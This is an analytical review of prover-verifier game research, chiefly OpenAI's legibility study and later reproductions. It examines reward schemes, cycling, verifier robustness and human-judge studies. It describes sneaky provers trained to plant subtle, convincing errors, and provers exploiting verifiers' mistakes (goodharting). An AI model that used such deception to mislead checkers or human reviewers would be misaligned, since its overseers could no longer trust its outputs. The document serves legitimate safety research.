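Solution C has the wrong answer, as the sneaky role requires, but it is unconvincing. SRC gives it −1, the same as D. CGC gives it two points more than D, so the prover can earn a lot of reward just by getting answers wrong. SRC puts more weight on being convincing, and Kirchner and colleagues found it the most effective of the three for legibility and used it for the main run. Training was less regular with the other two, as a later section describes.

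The paper's equilibrium theorem requires every solution that suits the prover's role to receive a higher reward than every solution that does not. SRC does not meet this requirement, because a correct solution with $V'=0.3$ would give the sneaky prover a reward of −0.3, more than it gets for the incorrect solution C. The theorem therefore does not cover the reward used in the main run. SRC rewards are also a poor record of progress, because adding one point to every score in a batch leaves them unchanged. The paper plots the verifier's scores instead.

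### What resetting and mixing do to cycles

Forgetting may also cause cycles outside debate. In *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2018) discuss generative adversarial networks, in which a generator makes fake data and a discriminator learns to recognise it. The discriminator is normally trained on the newest fakes but not earlier ones. In their illustration, the real data form a ring of eight clusters. The generator concentrates on one cluster until the discriminator pushes it to the next. It eventually returns to the first, where the discriminator can no longer tell that it is producing too much data. Liang and colleagues conjecture that the cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which neural networks lose old skills while learning new ones.

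Training on old examples can reduce forgetting. *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) found that adding a single old fake to the training data improved convergence in a toy generative adversarial network. In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues restarted the verifier each round and trained it on solutions from all earlier provers together, so it had no earlier training to forget. They reported that an exploit from one round no longer convinced the verifier in the next, and the prover had to look for another.

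This resembles fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of its opponent's past strategies instead of the latest one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the exploitability of the average strategy then goes to zero in finite two-player zero-sum games. But as in the game $xy$, the average can hide what the newest strategy is doing. If each checkpoint in rock-paper-scissors is the best response to the average of all earlier ones, with ties going to the move that the last checkpoint did not play, the sequence is rock, paper, paper, then three scissors, three rocks, three papers and so on. After 15 checkpoints, the average contains 4 rocks, 5 papers and 6 scissors. The best reply to that average gains only 1/15 of a point per game, but rock beats checkpoint 15 every time because that checkpoint always plays scissors.

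The guarantee does not cover the OpenAI run, because only the verifier trained against a mixture, the prover trained against only the newest verifier, and the game was not zero-sum. Training against a mixture can also still produce cycles. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that uniform mixing can waste many games on much weaker opponents. In the OpenAI run the number of solutions per problem was fixed, so as rounds accumulated, some sources had to contribute fewer solutions. A small verifier might also lack the capacity to learn defences against all the old exploits at once. The benefit of mixing can be modest. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, added past opponents to the training of attackers and defenders for tool-using agents, safe task completion rose from 51.73% to 54.09% in a single-run comparison.

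The prover's weights are reset at the start of each round, so its accuracy returns to its starting value, and this regular fall is not a sign of cycling. Resetting also means that every sneaky prover starts from the same weights, which makes the number of training steps it needs to fool the verifier comparable between rounds. If the verifiers were cycling, this number should drop again whenever one of them lost a defence, and some old exploits should start to work on later verifiers.

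Checking for the second sign requires cross-play, in which the researchers would score each round's sneaky solutions with the verifiers from all later rounds, preferably on problems that none of those verifiers had trained on. Kirchner and colleagues do not report such a comparison, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) includes a similar one for Go programs, in which every adversary plays every victim from repeated rounds of attack and defence.

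### The main run

Within each round, both provers became steadily more convincing to the verifier. The helpful prover's accuracy rose for most of the round, then fell near the end. The sneaky prover eventually produced mostly incorrect solutions, and in the first few rounds the verifier came to score these at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. In later rounds, the sneaky prover took more steps to fall below 10% accuracy.

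Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the helpful prover deteriorated because it shared weights with the sneaky one. Training the model to give wrong answers under one prompt could have affected its answers under the other. SRC allows a second explanation. In the helpful role, a wrong solution scoring slightly above average is penalised less than a right one scoring below average, so the reward sometimes favours the wrong answer. Training the two roles in separate models with the same reward would help distinguish these causes, but the paper does not report that comparison for the helpful prover.

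The timing of the decline depends on when the researchers ended each round. They stopped training the prover once the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions were as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones, so each round ended when the current verifier had failed. The curves do not show whether the helpful prover would have recovered, levelled off or continued to decline after that point. Some curves also plot the completed fraction of the round on the horizontal axis, which makes short and long rounds equally wide and hides the growing number of steps per round.

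The stopping rule also complicates the comparison between rounds. The helpful prover's final accuracy rose from round to round, which Kirchner and colleagues take as a sign that it was using the verifier's feedback effectively. But the sneaky prover took longer to succeed in later rounds, so those rounds lasted longer and gave the helpful prover more training. They saw no qualitative difference in some other runs with fixed-length rounds, which makes it less likely that the extra training explains the whole increase.

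Another reason for caution is how the researchers chose the verifier's training mixture. They mainly tuned the share of solutions from earlier rounds, based on whether robustness increased across rounds. The main run therefore shows that steady improvement is possible with a suitable mixture, but it provides little evidence of how often an untuned run would improve. The researchers reused the same share for other verifier sizes without retuning it, so improvement at those sizes is better evidence that the pattern is not an artefact of tuning.

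The provers' styles also changed over the run. Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. By the end of the first round, its area under the ROC curve was close to 1, which is perfect separation. It stayed near 0.5, which is chance, throughout the last round. By then the sneaky prover's style no longer made its solutions easy to identify, although this does not prove that the verifier learned to check the mathematics.

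By OpenAI's account, prover-verifier training improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the final accuracies as 60% and 80%, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They compared the helpful provers at their last checkpoints, where accuracy had already begun to fall, so using an earlier checkpoint might have narrowed the gap.

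### Attacks on the saved verifiers

Kirchner and colleagues froze verifiers of several sizes from five rounds of training, then trained new provers against them in the sneaky role only. They ran this fresh-attacker test because one model had played both roles, so the number of steps might have grown because training it to be helpful slowed its progress at being sneaky, not because the verifiers improved.

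The researchers gave the attackers each of the three rewards in turn. With SRC or CGC, an attack succeeded when 95% of the attacker's solutions were incorrect and these incorrect solutions scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct solutions from the same round. With the score-only reward, an attack succeeded when the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%. That attacker was not instructed to give wrong answers, so such a fall meant that training for a high verifier score had made it less accurate.

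The attackers generally needed more steps to beat verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to beat. With verifiers that had a hundredth of the prover's compute, none of the three attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps in any round after round 0. The round 0 verifier had seen only the base prover's natural mistakes, so one round of solutions from trained provers was enough to stop the attacks within that limit. The SRC and score-only attackers could still exploit verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute, the size used in the main run, until round 4.

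These tests largely rule out weight sharing as the explanation for the increase, because the new attackers had no helpful role to learn. They are also evidence against a simple cycle in which each verifier loses what the previous one had learned, because such a cycle should have made at least some later verifiers easy to fool again.

The results are weaker evidence about the distance from equilibrium, because Kirchner and colleagues measured how long an attacker took to cross a threshold, not how much the best attacker could gain. For SRC and CGC, the threshold depended on how convincing the helpful prover had become, so an attack could take longer because the threshold had risen. The score-only attack does not have this problem because its threshold was the same in every round.

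All the attackers also learned by reinforcement learning from the verifier's scores. None used the verifier's gradients or searched directly for a text that would fool it. Kirchner and colleagues describe the attacks as far from complete and recommend adding common attacks of both kinds. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* supports their caution, reporting that a Go program trained against known adversaries can still be vulnerable to new ones.

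A second test, best-of-n selection, required no further training. The verifier scored $n$ solutions to a problem, and the researchers kept the one it rated highest. A better prover would improve this result even with an unchanged verifier, because it would supply fewer wrong solutions. For each problem, Kirchner and colleagues therefore used $n/2$ correct and $n/2$ incorrect solutions, drawn from up to 2,560 attempts by the helpful prover of the same round. A verifier that scored at random would choose a correct solution half the time.

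Balanced best-of-n accuracy becomes more sensitive to rare mistakes as $n$ grows. With $n=1{,}000$, the verifier chooses wrongly if it scores even one of the 500 incorrect solutions above all the correct ones. This accuracy rose over the rounds, so the later verifiers were better at judging the provers they had helped to train.

This improvement could have come from either the verifier or the prover. Each verifier judged only the prover from its own round, whose correct and incorrect solutions may have become easier to tell apart. Testing every verifier on every round's solutions would have separated the two effects. The wrong solutions also came from a prover whose task was to solve the problems correctly, so the test measures a verifier's resistance to selection among honest mistakes, not to deliberate deception. The test also left out problems that a prover almost always or almost never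 solved, because they did not yield enough of both correct and incorrect solutions.

### What human judges could detect

In the main human study, 75 paid contractors had up to 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgments of solutions from the initial model, the helpful prover at the end of each round, and the correctness-only model after 3,000 and 7,000 steps. They randomly assigned each contractor a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. Contractors worked for at most four hours and received no feedback on their judgments.

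The contractors judged solutions from later rounds more accurately and quickly. By the end of training, the helpful prover's solutions were about as easy to judge as the initial model's, although the prover was much better at mathematics. Training for correctness alone made solutions harder to judge, and the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised ones. This is good evidence that training against a small verifier also helped people, at least on easy problems under time pressure.

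Kirchner and colleagues removed four contractors whose results were indistinguishable from guessing. They also left out problems on which a prover's 128 sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the problems in each round. The study therefore concentrates on problems that the models solved only some of the time. It did not include the sneaky prover, so the incorrect solutions were failed attempts to solve the problem.

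The evidence on deliberate deception comes from an earlier pilot with only 10 contractors, who had one minute per solution. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions was fairly high at first but fell over the rounds. However, they saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice would have raised their accuracy in later rounds and fatigue would have lowered it, so the decline could reflect fatigue, subtler flaws or both. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their appendix, but their abstract reports the decline without qualification.

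Some separate evidence suggests that the flaws became subtler. GPT-4 rated short portions of the sneaky solutions for validity. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the lowest rating within a solution stayed very low, as expected if the prover was confining its errors to fewer places. In one high-scoring solution from round 3, the prover divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons of paint instead of three. The remaining steps follow from that error. Another high-scoring solution from the same round makes a more obvious error, giving November 11 days.

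If the pilot's result is real, the training that made verifiers harder to fool also made the prover better at fooling people. If someone deployed the model in its sneaky role, the helpful prover's gains would not offset this. The main study cannot confirm or rule out the pilot's result because its contractors never faced an adversarial prover.

### Repeats and an outside reproduction

Kirchner and colleagues do not report repeating the main run with different random seeds. The closest they came was a set of runs using other verifiers, with about 1/1,000 to 1/63 of the prover's compute, and training went largely the same way. Much smaller and much larger verifiers gave different results, which a later section covers. The pattern also held qualitatively when they started from models without the mathematical finetuning.

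These variations make it unlikely that the overall pattern was an accident of one run, but they do not show how much the number of steps to a successful attack would vary by chance. Without that figure, a small increase between two rounds is hard to interpret, and a brief reversal could be noise or the start of a cycle.

Kim and Lee later reproduced the method with small open models, using Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. Because training was otherwise too slow, they scaled the verifier's scores to a standard spread within each batch and gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, so it did not have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid. They also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and trained the verifier to classify solutions individually instead of comparing them.

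The helpful prover's accuracy again began to fall after a certain number of steps. In round 4, the sneaky prover failed to reach the helpful prover's verifier score in eight passes through the training problems, and Kim and Lee stopped there. This matches OpenAI's stated criterion for ending training, which is that the sneaky prover can no longer write incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

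The helpful prover was still weak at mathematics when that criterion was met. It solved 22.3% of the test problems, compared with 9.6% for the base model and 57.0% for a model trained only for correctness. The prover-verifier game thus closed about 27% of the gap between those two models in this reproduction, compared with half in the original. Kim and Lee suspect that their prover fell short partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. The sneaky prover's failure shows that it had stopped finding convincing errors within the training budget, but the helpful prover may still have had much to learn.

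## Rewards and verifier sizes for which the rounds did not progress steadily

In OpenAI's main run, the sneaky prover generally needed more training steps to fool the verifier as the rounds went on. Kirchner and colleagues also published runs with other prover rewards or verifier sizes, and several of these progressed less steadily. Of all published runs, one of these comes closest to showing an attacker whose success rises and falls.

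### The CGC run

That run used the correctness-gated convincingness (CGC) reward, which gives the prover the verifier's score when the answer suits its role and −2 otherwise. The verifier had a thousandth of the prover's compute, as in the main run. Each round ended once the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones and fewer than 5% of the sneaky prover's answers were correct. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed to match the helpful prover's scores fell from round 1 to round 3, then rose from round 5.

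Within a round, the sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong answers but was slower to make them convincing than with the signed relative convincingness (SRC) reward of the main run. One would expect this from the reward formulas. Under CGC, the sneaky prover gets a higher reward for almost any wrong answer than for a right one, whereas SRC also penalises wrong answers that score below average.

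The fall between rounds 1 and 3 is harder to explain. Every verifier started from the same weights and trained for the same amount of time, and only the solutions it was trained on changed from round to round. If the round 3 verifier really was easier to fool than the round 1 verifier, training on solutions from trained provers had made it worse.

### Style as a shortcut for the verifier

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers drifted into different writing styles, which they call separation. Because helpful solutions are mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly incorrect, a verifier can then score well in training by recognising the style, without learning to check the mathematics. This difference in style is the language-model version of the "tell" that Anil and colleagues had warned about.

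The researchers gave the verifier equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each round's prover, but the verifier could still use style as a shortcut if they pooled the two roles before balancing. Suppose the helpful prover is right 60% of the time and the sneaky prover 5% of the time, and each writes the same number of solutions. The helpful prover then writes about 92% of the correct solutions, and the sneaky prover writes about 70% of the incorrect ones. A verifier that labelled every solution in the helpful style "correct" and every one in the sneaky style "incorrect" would be right about 81% of the time on the balanced set. Balancing within each role would make style useless as a clue, but it would take many samples, since a sneaky prover with 5% accuracy writes only one correct solution in 20.

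Kirchner and colleagues measured separation with a discriminator, the same kind of very small classifier as in the main run. They trained a new one for every 400 steps of prover training and reported its ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The discriminator scores how sneaky each solution looks, and its user flags those that score above a chosen threshold. A low threshold catches more sneaky solutions but also flags more helpful ones. The curve plots the share of sneaky solutions caught against the share of helpful ones wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold.

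The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen sneaky solution scores higher than a randomly chosen helpful one, counting a tie as half. If two sneaky solutions score 0.9 and 0.6 and two helpful ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the sneaky solution scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC well below that means the discriminator tends to score helpful solutions higher than sneaky ones, the reverse of what it should do.

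In the main run, the discriminator's AUC fell to about 0.5 by the last round, but with CGC the provers remained easy to tell apart throughout training. The discriminator was probably too small to check the arithmetic, so a high AUC is good evidence that the provers differed superficially. A low AUC is weaker evidence that they were alike, because a larger verifier might notice stylistic differences that the small discriminator missed.

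The contrast between the two rewards fits the hypothesis, but it does not establish that separation held the verifier back. A verifier that can already check the mathematics pushes the sneaky prover to imitate good solutions in every respect, including style, so low separation could be a result of robustness as well as a cause. The SRC run also recovered from a first round in which the provers were strongly separated. Kirchner and colleagues' hypothesis allows for this, since it concerns only solutions written after the provers have separated completely, which they think do not make the verifier more robust. A direct test, which the paper does not report, would have another model rewrite all the training solutions in one style without changing the mathematics. If separation is the problem, a CGC run with this step should progress more steadily.

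### Cycle, noise or slow learning

The number of steps to a successful attack does not show whether a model returned to an old strategy, and a single fall followed by a single rise would be at most one cycle. OpenAI observed that each exploit stopped working in the next round, but this can also happen in a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, each new checkpoint can beat the last one while old strategies still return later. The verifier's training mixture includes old solutions, which makes such a return less likely.

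The pattern could well be noise. The paper reports one CGC run from a single random seed, and three unrelated random numbers come out in descending order one time in six. The threshold for success also moved with the helpful prover's score, so the sneaky prover could have succeeded sooner in round 3 just because the helpful prover was less convincing then.

A comparison with Go shows that an attacker's poor results can make a defender look more robust than it is. For *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, researchers alternately trained a Go program and an adversary for nine rounds. The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did relatively badly against the programs they had trained to beat, but the round 9 adversary could beat every program in the series. The researchers concluded that the three weaker adversaries had got stuck in local minima, where small changes to their play brought no improvement.

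They could tell because they had played every adversary against every program. The same matches showed little sign of cycling. Except when they searched very few moves ahead, the programs typically beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, and the adversaries beat the earlier programs. Despite this steady progress, a separately trained adversary that had never played the intermediate programs won 81% of its games against the final program at a moderate search setting. Training that adversary took less than 5% of the compute used to train the program.

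A quick attack proves that a quick route exists, but a prover can get stuck and miss such a route. So if the CGC pattern is noise, the round 1 result may well be the misleading one. The round 1 verifier may have been just as weak as the round 3 verifier, with a prover that took longer to find a successful attack.

The verifier may also have learned slowly. In round 0 it trained only on solutions from the base prover, whose right and wrong solutions came from the same prompt and probably looked much alike. Solutions from the trained provers then gradually replaced these. If the new solutions were easy to separate by style, the round 3 verifier may have learned less mathematics than the round 1 verifier did. The later recovery could have come from styles that contradicted each other. If helpful solutions were long in one round and short in another, length would stop being a useful clue once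 the mixture contained both. A discriminator trained on a single checkpoint could still separate the provers perfectly. This conjecture would explain the rise from round 5 even though the AUC never fell.

Four further measurements would help to decide between these explanations.

| Measurement | Cycle | Noise | Slow learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train several new attackers against each saved verifier | Round 3 verifier reliably falls faster than round 1 | Attack times for the two verifiers overlap | Round 3 verifier reliably falls faster than round 1 |
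| Score old sneaky solutions with all later verifiers | Some exploits fail, then work again | No repeatable pattern of returns | Exploits mostly stay beaten once the verifier has learned to reject them |
| Retrain the round 3 verifier on more solutions from the same mixture | May help if the old defences were only diluted | Little effect on typical attack times | Attacks take longer |
| Continue for many more rounds | Repeated falls as old exploits return | Irregular ups and downs | A lasting rise |

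Training several attackers is the obvious first step, because it requires only the saved verifiers, not a repeat of the whole run. It would not distinguish a cycle from slow learning, so the old solutions are needed too. Testing a discriminator from one round on the solutions of another would also take little compute. An AUC well below 0.5 would show that the helpful and sneaky provers had swapped styles.

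Until someone makes these measurements, the CGC run is best described as irregular. It contains no evidence that either player returned to an abandoned strategy, and the separation hypothesis could explain the uneven progress without such a return.

### Verifiers that are too small or too large

The main run's steady progress did not hold for verifiers outside the middle range of sizes. When the verifier had 1/10,000 of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced provers that were bad at mathematics and hard to follow. In the paper's example from round 0, the task is to find the age of Shawna's father, who is five times as old as Shawna. Aliya is 3 and Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, so the correct answer is 45. The prover fills its solution with repetitive promises to introduce useful notations and concepts, calculates 3 times 5 as 190, switches from years to dollars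 and answers 385.

Training with a verifier as large as the prover failed in a different way. The provers became good at mathematics, but their solutions were poorly legible, and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds. Measuring only the prover's accuracy would have missed both problems.

Kirchner and colleagues offer an explanation for each end of the range. A verifier that is too weak may be unable to check the solutions, whatever it trains on. One that closely resembles the prover may be too predictable, because the sneaky prover can more easily simulate its mistakes. The second explanation could be tested with an equally large verifier from another model family, which should make different mistakes, but the paper does not include that comparison.

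Kim and Lee provide a little outside evidence about small verifiers. Their prover had 7 billion parameters, and in a preliminary experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier they saw only limited improvement in legibility. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier for their main experiments. The smaller verifier was a fourteenth of the prover's size, whereas OpenAI's training still worked with a thousandfold difference in compute. This suggests that a verifier's absolute ability to follow the mathematics matters more than its size relative to the prover, although parameters and compute are different measures, and Kim and Lee judged legibility by reading samples.

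Kirchner and colleagues also caution that unsuitable settings might explain the failures at both ends. They tuned the training mixture for the main run and reused it for the other verifier sizes and for CGC, which gave the main run an advantage in these comparisons. They kept the defaults from ChatGPT's training for most other settings, such as the learning rate.

The best mixture of data from different rounds is unclear, and nobody has published a systematic comparison for prover-verifier games. In a variant of the game, Kim and Lee doubled the weight of each successive round, so that after six rounds the newest would supply 51% of the mixture and the oldest less than 2%. Compared with equal shares, this gives the verifier more practice against the latest exploits but less protection against forgetting old ones.

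The rounds also differed in length. In the runs with the smallest and largest verifiers, the prover trained for a fixed 8,000 steps per round, while in the main run and the CGC run it stopped once the sneaky prover had succeeded. A prover that keeps training against a verifier it has already beaten has more time to start producing nonsense. Fixed-length and early-stopped rounds gave similar results elsewhere, which is somewhat reassuring, but a matched comparison at the smallest and largest verifier sizes would be more convincing.

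### Rewarding the verifier's score alone

In another set of runs, the prover had no assigned role and its reward was the verifier's score. Kirchner and colleagues call this iterative goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. This setup resembles ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model is trained to score highly with a reward model that was itself trained on human preferences.

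Each round ran until the prover's average accuracy over the last 80 steps dropped below 20%, a sign that it was exploiting the verifier's errors. The researchers then collected correct and incorrect solutions from checkpoints throughout the round and added them to the next verifier's training mixture. They again kept the total number of solutions per problem constant.

They tried verifiers from 1/10,000 of the prover's compute up to equal size. The collapse generally came later in later rounds, so the verifiers were becoming harder to exploit. The exception was a setback at 1/1,000, the same size as in the CGC run. Separation between helpful and sneaky provers cannot be the cause, because this training did not use those roles. Poor tuning of the mixture is also a less likely explanation than elsewhere, since the researchers had tuned it for this kind of training only at 1/1,000. Chance, or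 some limit on what a verifier of this size can learn from the mixture, is more plausible. The setback also weakens the case for blaming the uneven CGC run on separation alone.

Verifiers with about 1/300 to 1/100 of the prover's compute benefited most, while the smallest verifiers and the one as large as the prover gained less. Among verifiers with up to 1/100 of the prover's compute, larger ones also needed fewer rounds before the prover could no longer exploit them within 8,000 steps.

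Resistance to this kind of prover did not reliably carry over to others. When Kirchner and colleagues attacked verifiers of two sizes, about 1/1,000 and 1/300, with new provers trained on the SRC or CGC reward, robustness rose over the rounds in some cases but not in others. A prover rewarded only for its score is not instructed to plant subtle errors, so training on its mistakes may not prepare a verifier well for deliberate deception. The verifiers did get better at picking correct solutions from balanced sets written by the current prover, at the one size reported. Human judges were not significantly more accurate on solutions from later rounds, but this is weak evidence either way because it comes from the flawed pilot study and covers only three rounds.

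*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) later examined the same kind of multi-round training in ordinary RLHF, with far more repeat runs. The researchers trained reward models and policies for four rounds, using eight random seeds for nearly every set-up. A model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters, and reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters learned to predict its preferences. The researchers could therefore compare the score the policy was optimising with the larger model's score, which they wanted to improve. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but some remained after the fourth in every set-up, and for most methods the gains levelled off after about three rounds.

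Wolf and colleagues' comparisons bear on two of OpenAI's choices. Training each reward model on all the data collected so far worked best. Sampling from the old and new data to keep the total constant, as OpenAI did, was only slightly better than using the newest data alone. Part of the advantage probably comes from having more data, but the result suggests that OpenAI's fixed total may have slowed its verifiers' progress. Returning the policy to its initial weights every round, which OpenAI also did with its prover, was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights could not recover once they had over-optimised. Starting from a blend of the old and new weights improved the average result over the rounds, but the seeds that had over-optimised most strongly still failed to recover, so running only one of those seeds would have given a very different picture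 of the method.

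## Prover-verifier runs with other protocols and training methods

Kirchner and colleagues varied the prover's reward and the verifier's size but used a single protocol, in which the prover writes a full solution and the verifier scores it. Other researchers have let the verifier ask questions, divided the prover's work between two models, or trained a verifier to check single steps of a solution.

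### Letting the verifier ask questions

In the 2021 game the prover sends a single message, and the theorems about it require a verifier that never accepts a false claim. Hammond and Adam-Day object to that restriction and also argue that without it even a verifier-first equilibrium may be unreliable. Their example fails as printed. According to the proof, two of the prover's three strategies always get the most common true case rejected, but by the paper's own formulas both send message 1 in that case, and every verifier rule accepts message 1. Their claim is still sound, because the 2021 losses are averages. If one problem in 1,000 is a false case of a certain kind, accepting it 90% of the time adds only about 0.002 to the verifier's average loss.

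Hammond and Adam-Day's own protocol, nip (for "neural interactive proof"), lets the verifier question one prover several times before deciding. A variant, mnip, has two provers with the same goal who cannot communicate during questioning, so the verifier can cross-examine them. Both protocols replace average losses with worst-case ones. Let $\epsilon_c$ be the verifier's highest chance of rejecting any true case, and $\epsilon_s$ its highest chance of accepting any false one. In nip the losses are

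$$L_p = \epsilon_c - \epsilon_s, \qquad L_v = \epsilon_c + \epsilon_s.$$

A valid protocol is again one with $\epsilon_c + \epsilon_s < 1$, whatever a dishonest prover does. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the valid protocols are exactly the approximate verifier-first equilibria of this game. The approximation is very loose. If the best available protocol has a total error of 0.1, the theorem allows the prover's loss to be up to 0.9 above its minimum. A verifier that rejects a correct program 40% of the time and accepts a buggy one 50% of the time would qualify. The theorem therefore identifies which protocols are acceptable, but not where training would converge.

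Hammond and Adam-Day first tested small networks on graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the labels on their nodes. They trained with PPO for 5,000 steps on each of ten seeds. With nip, the verifier became almost perfect on valid instances, while the single-message game, debate and mnip brought no improvement. The task suits nip because the verifier can pick a random node in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. The verifier cannot ask anything in the single-message game, and this strategy is harder to learn with two provers.

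In the second task, which was closer to real use, the verifier had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. The dataset had 4,877 problems with two solutions each, one of which contained a subtle bug planted by GPT-4o-mini, typically an edit of about seven characters. The provers were GPT-4o and the verifiers were GPT-4o-mini. Training ran for eight rounds of expert iteration, in which each model was fine-tuned on the conversations that earned it a positive reward. As in OpenAI's run, both models restarted from their original weights every round and trained on all the data collected so far.

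Every protocol beat a verifier trained alone, with nip and mnip ahead by the widest margin, about 11%. The paper plots accuracy for each round, but its text does not give those figures or report whether accuracy had levelled off by the eighth round. The trend it discusses is a drift towards rejection.

### Verifiers that learn to reject

The verifier started out biased towards rejecting programs, both under debate and when it trained alone, and expert iteration made this bias worse. If it accepts 40 of 100 correct programs and 10 of 100 buggy ones, 130 of its verdicts are right, and 90 of those are rejections. The 60 correct programs it rejected never enter its training data, so it isn't trained to accept them.

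Hammond and Adam-Day suspect that debate suffered more than nip because the debater arguing for rejection needs to point to only one bug, while the opponent has to defend every line.

To correct the drift, they kept some conversations regardless of the verifier's verdict and replaced that verdict with the true label. The share of conversations treated this way started at 80% and fell steadily to zero. In the example above, this would raise acceptances from 31% to 47% of the first round's training data. The change greatly reduced the drift. It also cut the share of programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts for every protocol, and debate did particularly well on this measure. Average accuracy rose for some protocols and fell for others.

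The verifier trained alone became much more accurate with this correction, so some of the 11% advantage of nip and mnip probably came from comparing them with a poorly trained verifier.

Other kinds of joint training can fail in the same way. *CoVerRL* (2026) trains a generator and verifier together without known answers, using the generator's most common answer as the label. The game is not adversarial, but the baseline's verifier still came to reject almost everything, and final accuracy fell from about 0.45 to nearly zero. The paper attributes this to training data in which solutions that reach the majority answer resemble each other while wrong ones vary widely. Its own method trained on equal numbers of each and avoided the collapse, but it also changed the reinforcement learning algorithm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balancing.

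*$V_1$* (2026) describes two other ways such training can collapse. The verifier may give every solution a safe middling score, or the generator may write empty solutions because they are easy to judge. The verifier's loss could look good in the second case, which is a reason to track the generator's accuracy too.

The drift in the code experiment is better documented than most, since Hammond and Adam-Day report variation across ten seeds. But they did not freeze the verifier and train a new prover against it, or match players from different rounds against each other. Their measure of worst-case performance used the provers from the same run. They did not use the training methods that their theory recommends for finding verifier-first equilibria, and they say in their 2025 conference slides that training algorithms still need much progress.

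### One model to solve and another to explain

To avoid the legibility tax seen in OpenAI's run, Kim and Lee separate finding the right answer from writing a solution that a weak verifier can check. They first train a solver for correctness alone and freeze it. A second model, the translator, then rewrites the solver's work to make it easier to check.

The translator plays two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, even if it is wrong. The sneaky translator receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier learns to accept solutions with correct answers and reject the rest.

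Kim and Lee prove that the players are at a verifier-first equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

- The faithful translator always gives the solver's answer.
- The verifier fully accepts every faithful translation whose answer is correct.
- The verifier fully rejects every possible text whose answer is wrong.

The solver does not have to be right. If it makes a mistake, the faithful translator repeats the mistake and the verifier rejects it.

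The game that Kim and Lee trained differs from the one they analysed. The theorem assumes a perfect verifier, a standard that the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the experiment is unlikely to meet. It also assumes that an output that fits the translator's role always earns more than one that does not, but in the experiment an output that fitted the role and scored below average earned −2, the same as one that broke the role. When the solver was wrong, the theorem requires a faithful translation to earn more the further its score exceeds the average. In the experiment it earned less, which is a sensible way to discourage convincing mistakes.

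Training ran for eight rounds on grade-school mathematics, and the translator and verifier were reset each round. A round ended early if the sneaky translator's average score overtook the faithful translator's on problems that the solver had got right. Curves were published for only the first two rounds. The share of faithful translations that kept the solver's answer rose to nearly 100%, and the sneaky translator needed more steps in round 2 than in round 1 to find convincing wrong solutions. The increase in steps is consistent with the verifier becoming more robust, but it is a single comparison between two rounds and doesn't show whether the trend continued through the other six.

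The translator was 56.9% accurate on the test set, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%. The method therefore avoids the loss of accuracy that Kim and Lee saw when they reproduced the ordinary game. This is only weak evidence about the new game's dynamics, because the faithful translator can keep the solver's answer mostly by copying. Its prompt contains that answer and an instruction to end with it.

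It is less clear whether the translations became easier to check. Kim and Lee did not test this with people, though they observed that the faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured. In their published example, the task is to find the total number of books borrowed over two days, with 42 on the first day and three times as many on the second. By round 8, the faithful translator writes 42 for the first day, calculates 126 for the second and answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps but answers 126. A reader has to do the missing addition to see which answer is right. One example cannot establish a trend, but it shows that a shorter solution is not always easier to check.

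Kim and Lee call the training dynamics stable, but they do not report results from repeated seeds, cross-play between rounds or fresh attackers trained against a saved verifier.

### Planting errors in single steps

A verifier that scores a whole solution gives little help in finding the mistake. In *SPC* (2025), short for "self-play critic", Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained a critic, which acts as the verifier, to judge one step at a time. Its opponent, the sneaky generator, takes a correct step from another model's solution and rewrites it with an error. Both began as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and first learned their roles from examples.

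Since nobody had labelled the new steps, Chen and colleagues tested whether each planted error made the solver fail. They had the solver, the model that wrote the original solution, finish it several times from the correct step and several times from the altered one. An error counted as valid if the solver succeeded at least 75% of the time from the correct step and never from the altered one. Because this test measures only a step's effect on the solver's success, a true but confusing step that always derailed the solver would also count as an error, and the critic would then lose for accepting it.

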